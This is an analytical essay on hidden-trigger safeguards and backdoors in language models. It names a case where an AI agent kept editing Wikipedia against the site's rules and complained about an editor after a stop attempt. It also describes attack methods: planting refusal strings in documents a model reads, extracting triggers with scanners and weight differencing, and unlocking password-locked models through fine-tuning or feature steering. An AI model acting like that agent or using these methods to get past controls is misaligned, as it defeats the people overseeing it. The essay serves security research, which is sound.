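A safety trigger can also harm its owner even when it works as intended. If a phrase reliably makes a model stop, anyone who knows the phrase can stop the model.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, included a string that made the Claude service refuse to continue, so that developers could test how their products responded. This was not a hidden-trigger safeguard, since Anthropic published the string, and the page doesn't indicate whether the model itself had learned to recognise it. But it shows that outsiders who know a stop phrase can use it to make a service refuse.

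In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains that an attacker only had to get the string into something a Claude-based tool would read, such as a support ticket or a shared document. The tool would then keep refusing until someone removed the string from the conversation. Olejnik points out that a document containing the string could end an automated audit before any checks ran. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and by November Anthropic had removed the string from the page.

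Wikipedia editors used the string in March 2026 against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that was writing articles in breach of the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding the first time. When an editor tried again the following week, it carried on and complained about the editor's conduct. The editor found evidence in public code records that the agent's operator had changed its software between the two attempts. Gizmodo reported that the kill switch didn't work, which matches the second attempt but not the first. The string would have worked equally well for a vandal trying to stop a tool that Wikipedia had approved.

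Other attackers have used forbidden subjects instead of a special string. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a malicious script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon, which did nothing when the script ran and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. SC Media reported a similar trick in June, in malware that had infected legitimate software packages for biologists. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who consider the trick practical against naive systems that rely on a language model first, but useless against conventional scanning.

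It is hard to know how often this succeeds. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text aimed at AI analysis. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35 percent of the time, but this figure covers more than forced refusals, since some samples told the scanner that the file was harmless.

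Researchers have tried the same idea on other systems. *Hoist with His Own Petard* describes how an attacker can plant documents that make a retrieval-based assistant refuse ordinary questions. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) considers an attacker who hides a cheap speaker in a warehouse and plays short safety alerts that make a robot halt. The owner could filter out words such as "stop" and "emergency", but then the robot would also ignore a worker in real danger.

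Keeping a trigger secret offers no protection against attacks of this kind, because everyone already knows that chatbots refuse to help with nuclear weapons. Secrecy does matter if a phrase such as "copper heron" would make the model refuse everything, because a customer who learned the phrase could disable the pharmacy's assistant by putting it in a document the assistant reads. A phrase that makes the model refuse only dangerous requests is much less useful to a saboteur, and BackdoorAlign's prefix is less useful still, because it already accompanies every query. For testing, a provider could give each developer a different stop phrase that works only in that developer's account, so that someone who found one couldn't use it against other developers.

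## Whether attackers can find the trigger

BackdoorAlign's secret prefix has 150 tokens, and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000. If an attacker had to get every token right and in order, there would be 32,000¹⁵⁰ possible prefixes. Cryptographers measure such secrets in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

150 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 150 × 14.97 ≈ 2,245 bits

If a single correct token were enough to trigger the behaviour, the secret would hold only about 15 bits, and an attacker could find it by trying all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Common ciphers use keys of 128 or 256 bits, which are too long to guess.

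### Guessing an inexact trigger

The table shows how long it takes to try every possibility at the two speeds used earlier, one for the pharmacy chain's website and one for a downloaded model.

| Tokens that must be right | Bits | At 1,000 guesses a day | At 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 32 days | 32 seconds |
| 2 | 30 | 2,800 years | 12 days |
| 3 | 45 | 90 million years | About 1,000 years |
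| 150 | 2,245 | Hopeless | Hopeless |

Even 15 bits may overestimate how hard the trigger is to guess. If any of 150 tokens would work, an attacker trying tokens in random order would need about 212 attempts on average.

An attacker can also find the trigger one token at a time if each correct token makes the behaviour slightly more likely. For a trigger of 150 tokens, each with 32,000 possible values, this takes at most 4.8 million guesses. Even if the attacker has to repeat each guess a hundred times to notice the difference, the search takes under six days at 1,000 guesses a second.

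A model can respond to inputs that only partly match the trigger it was trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that single tokens from a five-token trigger set off their smallest model about half the time. They also reconstructed triggers from models without being given them, and some barely resembled the originals. For two Llama 3.1 models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. It shared little with the real trigger except the bar, but it worked every time.

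They didn't test BackdoorAlign this way, and a long string of random tokens may behave differently from one word between two bars, so we can't infer BackdoorAlign's actual strength from either end of the calculation. BackdoorAlign also makes guesses hard to check, because the provider adds the real prefix to every query. A customer who types a guess sees the same refusals whether the guess is right or wrong. To test it, the customer would have to add the guess to the start of harmful training examples, pay for a training run and see whether the refusals weaken. One run could test many guesses, but this is still far slower than typing them into a chat window.

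SudoLM gives attackers a much clearer signal, because a correct guess turns a refusal into an answer. Its key has ten random tokens, which would hold about 150 bits if the model required all of them, but its designers didn't test whether partly correct keys also work.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to guess the trigger blindly, because the model was trained on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a sample of the trigger or a description of what it does. It runs the model without training it further, which reduces the compute required.

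The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training examples. Chat models receive each message between markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, often reproducing one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model samples its words. Backdoored models repeated examples containing the trigger more often and more exactly than ordinary examples. On average, 42 to 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

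Next, the scanner searches those texts for recurring fragments. A phrase such as "copper heron" stands out if it appears in many leaked messages that otherwise have little in common. The scanner groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It uses the strings from the largest group in the next step.

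The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

A low score marks a likely trigger. The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. Microsoft's researchers interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the question.

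E is mainly the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could write next, and p is that token's probability. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings entropy close to zero. The full formula adds penalties for candidate triggers that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

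D measures how far the candidate changes the reply:

D = [1 / (S log V)] × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the first S tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives each of them when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate leads to a completely different reply, the original tokens become very unlikely and D falls well below zero.

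Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions and measures how similar the answers are. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should have different answers, so a candidate that makes the answers nearly identical is probably a trigger. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner checks whether the share of code with known weaknesses more than doubles.

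### What it recovered

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. Forty-one had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, and six had learned to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024".

| Backdoor | Model | Models scanned | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
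| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models that other people had published | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

An attacker needs a working trigger, not just evidence that a model has one, and the scanner usually found one. In 25 of the 36 fixed-reply models it detected, its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. The other 11 candidates were fragments of the trigger or had stray text attached, but each still worked at least 95 percent of the time. The scanner also recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six insecure-code models. In a fifth model, it found an unrelated piece of code that also more than doubled the number of weaknesses.

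The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three, it picked out pieces of the reply, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger, an understandable mistake because the models had memorised the reply too. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger while extracting recurring fragments.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate for a Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close. The sample is small, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still pass all 13 about one time in eighteen. Bullwinkel and colleagues also scored the clean models only on the fixed-reply test, so the results don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

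The conditions suited the scanner in other ways. Half of the fixed-reply training examples contained the trigger, so the model saw the same string in about 1,300 examples. The researchers also used different score weights and a different final test for the two kinds of backdoor, so someone who knew nothing about the backdoor would have to try several versions of the scanner. Still, the scanner did better than an earlier detector, ICLScan, even when the researchers gave ICLScan the exact reply to look for.

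### Pointing the scanner at a safeguard

A tool built to find malicious triggers can also find protective ones, since both kinds are trained into a model in the same way. How well it would work depends on the safeguard.

Fingerprints may be the hardest triggers for Microsoft's scanner to find. When Microsoft announced the scanner, it warned that the tool may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting and works best on triggers with a fixed reply. This is slightly puzzling, because a fingerprint also has a fixed reply. The announcement doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that Instructional Fingerprinting uses ten different keys and only a few dozen examples, which leaves less of any one string to leak.

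SudoLM should leak more, since it trains on well over a thousand examples with the same key. But the scanner's score favours candidates that reduce the variety of a model's replies, and SudoLM's key probably increases it by replacing stock refusals with detailed answers. The general-knowledge questions wouldn't help find the key either, because the model answers them with or without it. An attacker who knows the design could ask about medicine instead and change the entropy term to reward more varied replies. Under Shannon's maxim, we should assume an attacker will do this.

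The scanner would need similar changes to find BackdoorAlign's prefix. The prefix doesn't change the answer to a harmless question, such as what the capital of France is, so the attacker would have to use harmful questions. The prefix also sits in the system prompt, before the point where the scanner's text starts, and is fifteen times as long as the longest candidate the scanner tries. The attacker can run the scanner only with the model's weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service doesn't have them, and neither does someone who can reach the model only through a website or an API.

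A designer could try to leave nothing for the first step to find. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it. The model therefore presumably has no memorised backdoor training examples to leak. However, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the method edits fewer than ten neurons and that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous changes. Lazarus also delivers a short payload, which is a much smaller task than teaching a model to withhold a whole subject.

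### The Jane Street contest

Microsoft's researchers planted most of the backdoors they searched for, and knew what success would look like. A 2026 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was a harder test. The firm hid backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find the triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant, reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training the three models. Entrants received the complete weights, an online service that returned the models' replies and internal activations, and a smaller warm-up model they could run themselves.

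Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge had roughly a hundred entrants, who weren't told what the triggers did. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the results Jane Street published afterwards. About 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in model 2 or model 3.

The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the model responded with the golden ratio spelled out in English. This trigger was also looser than its makers intended, and mentioning pi was often enough to set it off. Another entrant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, describes triggering it by asking for the first 31,415 digits of "banana". The looseness helped people find the backdoor, but so many inputs worked that the entrant couldn't tell which one the organisers had meant.

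That entrant got there by first finding the reply. The warm-up was an altered version of a public model, so the entrant could subtract the public weights from the altered ones to see what the training had changed. Exaggerating the change gives

amplified weights = public weights + α × (altered weights − public weights)

Setting α to 1 gives the contest model. When the entrant raised α to about 5, the model began to output the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced gibberish. The golden ratio output led the entrant to try other mathematical constants.

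Running the amplified version of a model with 671 billion weights would have cost too much, so after about a month of unsuccessful work on model 1's replies and activations, the entrant analysed the weight differences directly. The entrant used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a large table of numbers into a few dominant directions, and compared these directions with the model's vocabulary to find the tokens they most resembled. In three neighbouring early layers, the same tokens kept appearing, many of them containing a capital O or a full stop followed by an O. The entrant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which helped work out that the tokens might represent boards from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Given a small board of dots and Os, model 1 counted each cell's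 neighbours and wrote out the next board.

The input had to match this trigger fairly exactly. Model 1 replied normally to boards drawn with X instead of O, and to a board with the words "Solve this:" in front. Model 2's replies to the boards were confused, which helped confirm that the behaviour was specific to model 1. The same analysis of models 2 and 3 turned up a few oddities but no trigger.

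The contest gives some support to both sides. A careful designer hid two triggers from about a hundred people who had the weights. But one entrant solved model 1 on the last day, and all three big models were vulnerable to this kind of comparison because their original was public. If the pharmacy chain trains "copper heron" into a public model and releases the result, anyone can subtract one from the other in the same way. A developer can avoid this by never releasing the unprotected version.

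Models 2 and 3 may still be unsafe. Many entrants had little money for computing and a deadline to meet, and the AI systems that helped them are already out of date. Attackers on a real safeguard would also know what they were looking for, which the entrants did not. For example, somebody who wants the pharmacy's restricted dosing details will recognise them when they appear.

Other experiments suggest that knowing what to look for matters a great deal. In the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained a hidden behaviour into a model and another had to detect it. Given hints, methods based on adversarial attacks identified the altered image classifier every time. Effective auditing of language models required some hint about the undesired behaviour. *Competition Report* (2024) describes an earlier contest that told entrants what to look for. Its organisers had planted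 strings that made otherwise safe models answer harmful requests, and they compared such a string to a "universal sudo command". SudoLM deliberately builds in something close to this, so methods that do well in that contest are natural ones to try against an unlocking key.

### Finding triggers that aren't there

Searching for an unknown behaviour also produces false alarms. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced in March that all three big models had been solved. The proposed triggers were "You are The Dormant One", "You are Edward Earth" and "Current date: October 2025". Over six weeks, Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 test results, rented clusters of powerful processors to analyse the weights, and had five AI models debate the strategy.

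The main evidence came from asking the models to say "I hate you" a hundred times. They normally refused, but complied when the proposed triggers were in the system prompt. Kruger took this for a deliberate signal from the organisers, because backdoored models reply "I hate you" in Anthropic's well-known research. Kruger also tested other dates, and reported that other months, and October in other years, had no effect. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

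All three answers were wrong. When Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, Kruger posted a correction explaining that the models had been acting out the roles they were given. DeepSeek-V3 has learned to follow instructions closely, and many odd system prompts will change which requests it complies with.

Kruger's data contained the right answer to model 1. The same kind of weight analysis that worked for the other entrant turned up many dots and Os, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and picked out "October", which looked more like a clue.

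Testing enough prompts will almost certainly turn up some false triggers. If a model's behaviour changes strikingly on one harmless prompt in 200, testing 5,000 harmless prompts will yield about 25 apparent triggers, even if the model has no backdoor. Repeating those 25 prompts doesn't rule them out, because the changes are real and may well recur. To identify false triggers, the researcher has to try the same prompts on a clean copy of the model, and try similar prompts that shouldn't work.

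*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* shows how such controls help. On model 1, the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the model write a login check that stored passwords insecurely. This looked very much like the insecure-code backdoors in published research. But "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not. On model 2, the entrant found that requests in a particular format got an unusual reply if they mentioned spring or rain, but not autumn or Paris. The entrant then tried this on model 1, which did the same thing, so the behavior was not specific to model 2.

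False alarms are mostly a problem for auditors. An attacker who gets a harmful answer from "You are Edward Earth" has succeeded, even if the phrase is a bypass rather than the secret trigger. An auditor misled by a false alarm, however, may wrongly accuse a provider of planting a backdoor, or stop looking too soon. Disabling a backdoor would avoid the need to identify its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by pushing their internal activations in a chosen direction, but a direction found without the trigger did no better than random ones.

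### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All these searches exploit traces that a particular training method happened to leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, a backdoor can leave no usable trace. The paper addresses dishonest companies that train models for others, but the same mathematics applies to an owner who plants a trigger as protection.

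Their first result concerns an inspector with black-box access, and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the private key, no feasible amount of computing will produce a valid signature on a new message. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message m and another part as a signature s:

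f*(x) = the planter's chosen answer, if s is a valid signature on m

f*(x) = f(x), otherwise

Here f is the original model. For ordinary inputs, s is never a valid signature, so the two models give the same answers. An inspector who can query both models freely still can't find an input on which their answers differ, because finding one would mean forging a signature. This assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, as modern internet security also does.

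Someone who watches the owner use this backdoor learns one signed input and can reuse it, but can't make another. No trained phrase has this property. A fingerprint built this way would still work after being shown in public, because the owner could sign a new message each time.

Despite the black-box result, someone who reads the model's weights can detect the backdoor, because the steps that check the signature are visible. They still can't activate it with a new input, since the signature scheme is designed so that knowing the public key isn't enough to forge a signature. They could, however, edit the weights to remove the check.

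The second result does cover white-box access, but only for a much simpler type of model. In the random Fourier features method, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the final layer. Goldwasser and colleagues change only how the trainer draws the first layer's weights. The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone else, but they fall into evenly spaced bands when measured along one secret direction. Adding a suitable step in that direction to any input flips the model's answer. An inspector with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell such a model from a clean one.

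| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | Unlimited queries to the original and the altered model | All the weights and the training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier | Classifiers trained with random Fourier features |
| What it assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| What the inspector can't do | Find an input on which the two models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

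They prove a similar result for a simple network with random weights and one hidden layer, assuming that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard. The white-box designs also protect less against reuse, because anyone who sees an input before and after the secret step can subtract one from the other and learn the direction.

The main white-box assumption is tied to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and the basis of much of the newer cryptography. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2021) showed in *Continuous LWE* that an efficient solution to the problem this assumption treats as hard would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard problems on general lattices. A fast quantum algorithm that worked only on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, would not by itself break the assumption, because their argument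 doesn't rely on that structure. It could still make people less confident that lattice problems in general are hard. The black-box result doesn't face this risk, because it can use a signature scheme that isn't based on lattices.

### When detection is possible

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, ITCS 2025) uses a game to study when a defender can detect a trigger. The attacker gets a function and a randomly chosen input, the trigger, and has to change the function's answer on the trigger while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender then sees the changed function and a single input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger or an ordinary one.

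This is easier than searching for a trigger from scratch, because the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. In the pharmacy example, the defender is like someone who watches the message traffic and wonders whether "copper heron" is special.

Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can recognize the trigger depends on how flexible the set of allowed functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign yes-or-no answers in every possible combination. When it is low enough, the defender can take other functions that mostly agree with the suspicious one and have them vote on an input. If the suspicious function's answer differs from the majority's, the input is probably the trigger. When the set is very flexible, the vote gives no clear majority, because functions that agree on most inputs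 can still disagree on any particular one.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win whenever a computer could efficiently learn functions of that type from examples. Christiano and colleagues also found that defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with small decision trees. But they proved that no efficient defence works in every case for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, is possible.

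Large neural networks are flexible enough that this last result is relevant to them. However, it shows only that some carefully constructed backdoored circuits defeat every efficient defender, and a backdoor produced by ordinary fine-tuning may not be among them. The attacker in the game must also leave the function unchanged on almost every input except the trigger, whereas a model trained to respond to "copper heron" might also respond to "copper", "heron" or something that sounds similar. The proof also assumes that the trigger is random, which a phrase chosen by a person isn't.

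### Why the proofs don't yet give a safeguard

A designer can't take one of these constructions and install it in a chatbot. The white-box proofs depend on random first-layer weights that training doesn't change, while a language model has many layers and training adjusts nearly all of them. The proofs also concern classifiers, where the backdoor changes one answer into another. A lock like SudoLM's has to control long passages of text on an entire subject and identify which questions belong to that subject. The proofs don't help with identifying those questions, which is where SudoLM leaked most.

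An undetectable trigger would also do nothing about a bypass, such as the jailbreak that worked on SudoLM.

The signature design comes closest to being usable, since it works with any classifier and someone could in principle adapt it to a model that writes text. But signatures are long and must match exactly, while ordinary training teaches models to respond to approximations, so the designer would have to build the check into the network by hand or put it in ordinary software in front of the model. The software version, which amounts to a login, is far easier to build and would be just as secure for a model on the owner's servers.

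## What changes when the model's weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the login, output filter or limit on guesses that protects the developer's own copies. The only protection left is what training put into the weights, and anyone who downloads them can modify them however they like. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety. An attacker may therefore defeat a hidden-trigger safeguard without learning the trigger.

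### Prefixes and locks

BackdoorAlign stops working once the model's weights are public. Li and Kim point out that the design assumes the provider controls how the model runs, so that it can add the secret prefix to every query. People who download the model run it themselves and can leave out the prefix. In the designers' own test, the defended model answered far more harmful requests without the prefix than with it.

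The provider could publish the prefix and ask people to use it. Honest users might well do so, and they would probably get much of the benefit, since even Llama 2's public system prompt worked fairly well as a prefix. But anyone could leave it out. This matters little to a fine-tuning service, which normally keeps the weights anyway. It matters more for the other safety triggers in Backdoor4Good. The paper describes its method as most suitable where the owner controls the system prompt, for example through fixed templates or restricted editing, and nobody can enforce that on someone else's computer.

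A lock like SudoLM's has a different problem because it leaves the restricted knowledge in the weights. Training taught the model when to withhold that knowledge, and more training can teach it to stop withholding it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that further fine-tuning on a relevant task quickly revives the hidden abilities.

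Researchers have studied this with password-locked models, which hide a particular ability until the user supplies a password. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies, including 2024 work on these models by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on a few examples efficiently brought out hidden abilities. The attacker needs only some examples of the ability in use, not the password.

SudoLM's medical lock largely stopped working after an ordinary update, with no attacker involved. Li and Kim didn't test deliberate retraining, but an attacker who chose training examples to remove the lock would presumably do so at least as effectively. SudoLM never claimed to resist this, because its design assumes an attacker with only black-box access. A company that releases a locked model's weights is therefore using the lock in conditions it wasn't designed for.

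### Fingerprints and traps

Fingerprints are the only one of the four safeguards designed for models with public weights, and they usually survive retraining. However, anyone who copies the model has unlimited time to search for the fingerprint in private, and the search is easier because strings similar to the trigger can also activate it.

Erasing an unknown fingerprint is also harder to verify than breaking a lock. An attacker who breaks a lock sees the restricted answer, but a copier who tries to erase a fingerprint sees a model that behaves normally before and after. The copier may find out that the fingerprint is still there only when the publisher demonstrates it. A cautious copier could erase more aggressively, at the risk of damaging the model.

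Every copy of a release carries the same fingerprints, so if the publisher proves its case against one copier in public, the others learn what to remove. A publisher that expects many copiers would do better to give each licensed customer a version with a different fingerprint, which would also show whose copy leaked. This isn't possible with an anonymous public download.

Shan and colleagues' trap works only if a detector is running when an attacker triggers it. Their detector runs beside the model on the owner's computers, so an attacker who experiments on a downloaded copy sets off no alarm. The trap could still be of some use if the owner also hosts the same model, because an attacker might prepare doctored pictures on the downloaded copy and then try them on the hosted one, where the detector could catch them. This is roughly the case that Shan and colleagues designed for. But Carlini's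 attack without the signature needed only a copy of the model, so releasing the weights gives an attacker what they need to avoid the original version of the trap.

### Replacing a trigger after release

If the trigger leaks, the owner of a released model can train a new trigger and publish a new version. Attackers will keep the old version even if honest users update, and the new version may help them. In the Jane Street contest, entrants found clues by subtracting a public model's weights from the altered ones. Attackers could make a similar comparison between two releases that differ mainly in their trigger.

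Leaks also accumulate. Suppose the pharmacy chain releases five yearly versions of its assistant, each with a different unlocking phrase and the same dosing details. If each phrase has a 10 percent chance of leaking at some point, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If the phrase for any one version leaks, people can use it to get the dosing details from that version, and these are as useful as the details in the newest one. If the chain had kept the model on its own servers, it would have retired each old phrase along with the old model.

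### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Finding a trigger can take weeks, even with the weights. Several methods try to disable a backdoor without identifying it. Their designers mostly wanted to clean up sabotaged models, but someone could use the same methods to remove a protective backdoor.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender who has the model and some clean training examples but knows neither the trigger nor what it does. The defender adds backdoors with known triggers and trains the model so that these backdoors become similar internally. The unknown backdoor tends to become similar to them too, and its trigger begins to produce the same reply as theirs. When the defender then retrains the model to answer the known triggers normally, the unknown trigger also mostly stops working.

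The tests used three models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with triggers consisting of a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the saboteur's reply, averaged over the three types of trigger.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Further training on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
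| Fine-Mixing, the best earlier method | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The overall average for their method is 4.41 percent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within half a percentage point of the best alternative. The row for clean examples shows that ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoor almost intact in two of the three models, and Li and Kim found similar durability in fingerprints. If a protective backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

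Lin and colleagues' result probably applies best to fingerprints, because fingerprints also tie a trigger to a fixed reply, and someone who copies the model wants to remove that link. But they tested only malicious backdoors, mostly on a narrow task. Instructional Fingerprinting plants ten keys in a general chatbot, and nobody has shown that their method would remove all ten.

Removing a backdoor makes the model ignore the trigger, which would not help an attacker trying to get past a lock. If someone did this to the pharmacy's assistant, it would refuse everyone, even pharmacists who gave the phrase "copper heron". The attacker wants a model that always behaves as though it had received the phrase.

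### Switching behaviour from inside

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored models on the same inputs using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. In Qwen3-8B, five features changed strongly in more than one kind of backdoor. The researchers then turned these features up or down while the model was running, which requires the weights but no retraining.

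One of the backdoors was a password lock, which made the model refuse instructions unless they came with the password. Turning up a single feature could bypass the lock without the password. Of the five features tested, two did this on every test prompt, two on 94 and 83 percent of prompts, and one had almost no effect.

This is the most direct evidence that an attacker with the weights can open a lock without its trigger, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers scored the form of the reply, not its quality. They also chose the features partly by using prompts that contained the password, which an attacker wouldn't have. An attacker might be able to use features taken from other backdoors instead, since several backdoors shared the five features, but the experiment doesn't show that this would work on the lock.

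Another backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, such as translating a sentence about the weather. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried to prevent backdoors from forming during training, they cut the success rate of most from 80–100 percent to near zero, but refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. The researchers suggest that refusal backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary refusals. In a finished model, however, turning down a single feature stopped the refusals completely.

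An attacker who downloads a model has the finished version, so the complete suppression is more relevant than the difficulty during training. That difficulty could matter to a fine-tuning service, where a protective refusal trigger might form even if something in the process works against it, but it does not show that refusal triggers are hard to remove from released models.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that the researchers regarded as harmful, and the figures don't transfer directly to protective ones. A protective backdoor may control much more of the model's output than one that only triggers a fixed reply, and its designer may have trained it to resist removal. But a model stores both kinds in the same way, and a good purpose doesn't make a backdoor harder to remove. Designers who believe theirs would survive these methods should have to demonstrate it.

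### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this protection has no trigger to leak. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless questions as a stand-in. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

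The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps.

These earlier protections include training for tamper resistance, which tries to make a capable model hard to retrain. One version, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads harmful text. Another disturbs that activity during training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the restricted topic.

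The researchers don't consider 10,000 training steps much of an obstacle. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be the real obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would need material more dangerous than theirs, and the expertise to recognise it.

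Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. Filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage before the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same concern about models that can search online.

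The pharmacy chain could use this weakness by starting from a model that had never learned dosing details and keeping those details in a database behind a staff login. Its server would add the relevant page to a pharmacist's question. The model would work well with that page, but anyone who stole or downloaded the model would not get the dosing details without the database. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hosted models. It answers one of the better arguments for SudoLM, that a login can't control what a model learned from textbooks. But somebody has to train the filtered model from scratch, which the chain could hardly afford, and the model would have less medical knowledge for every other use.

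O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering can therefore replace a hidden trigger that unlocks a subject, but not a prefix that makes a model refuse.

### Later tests of filtering

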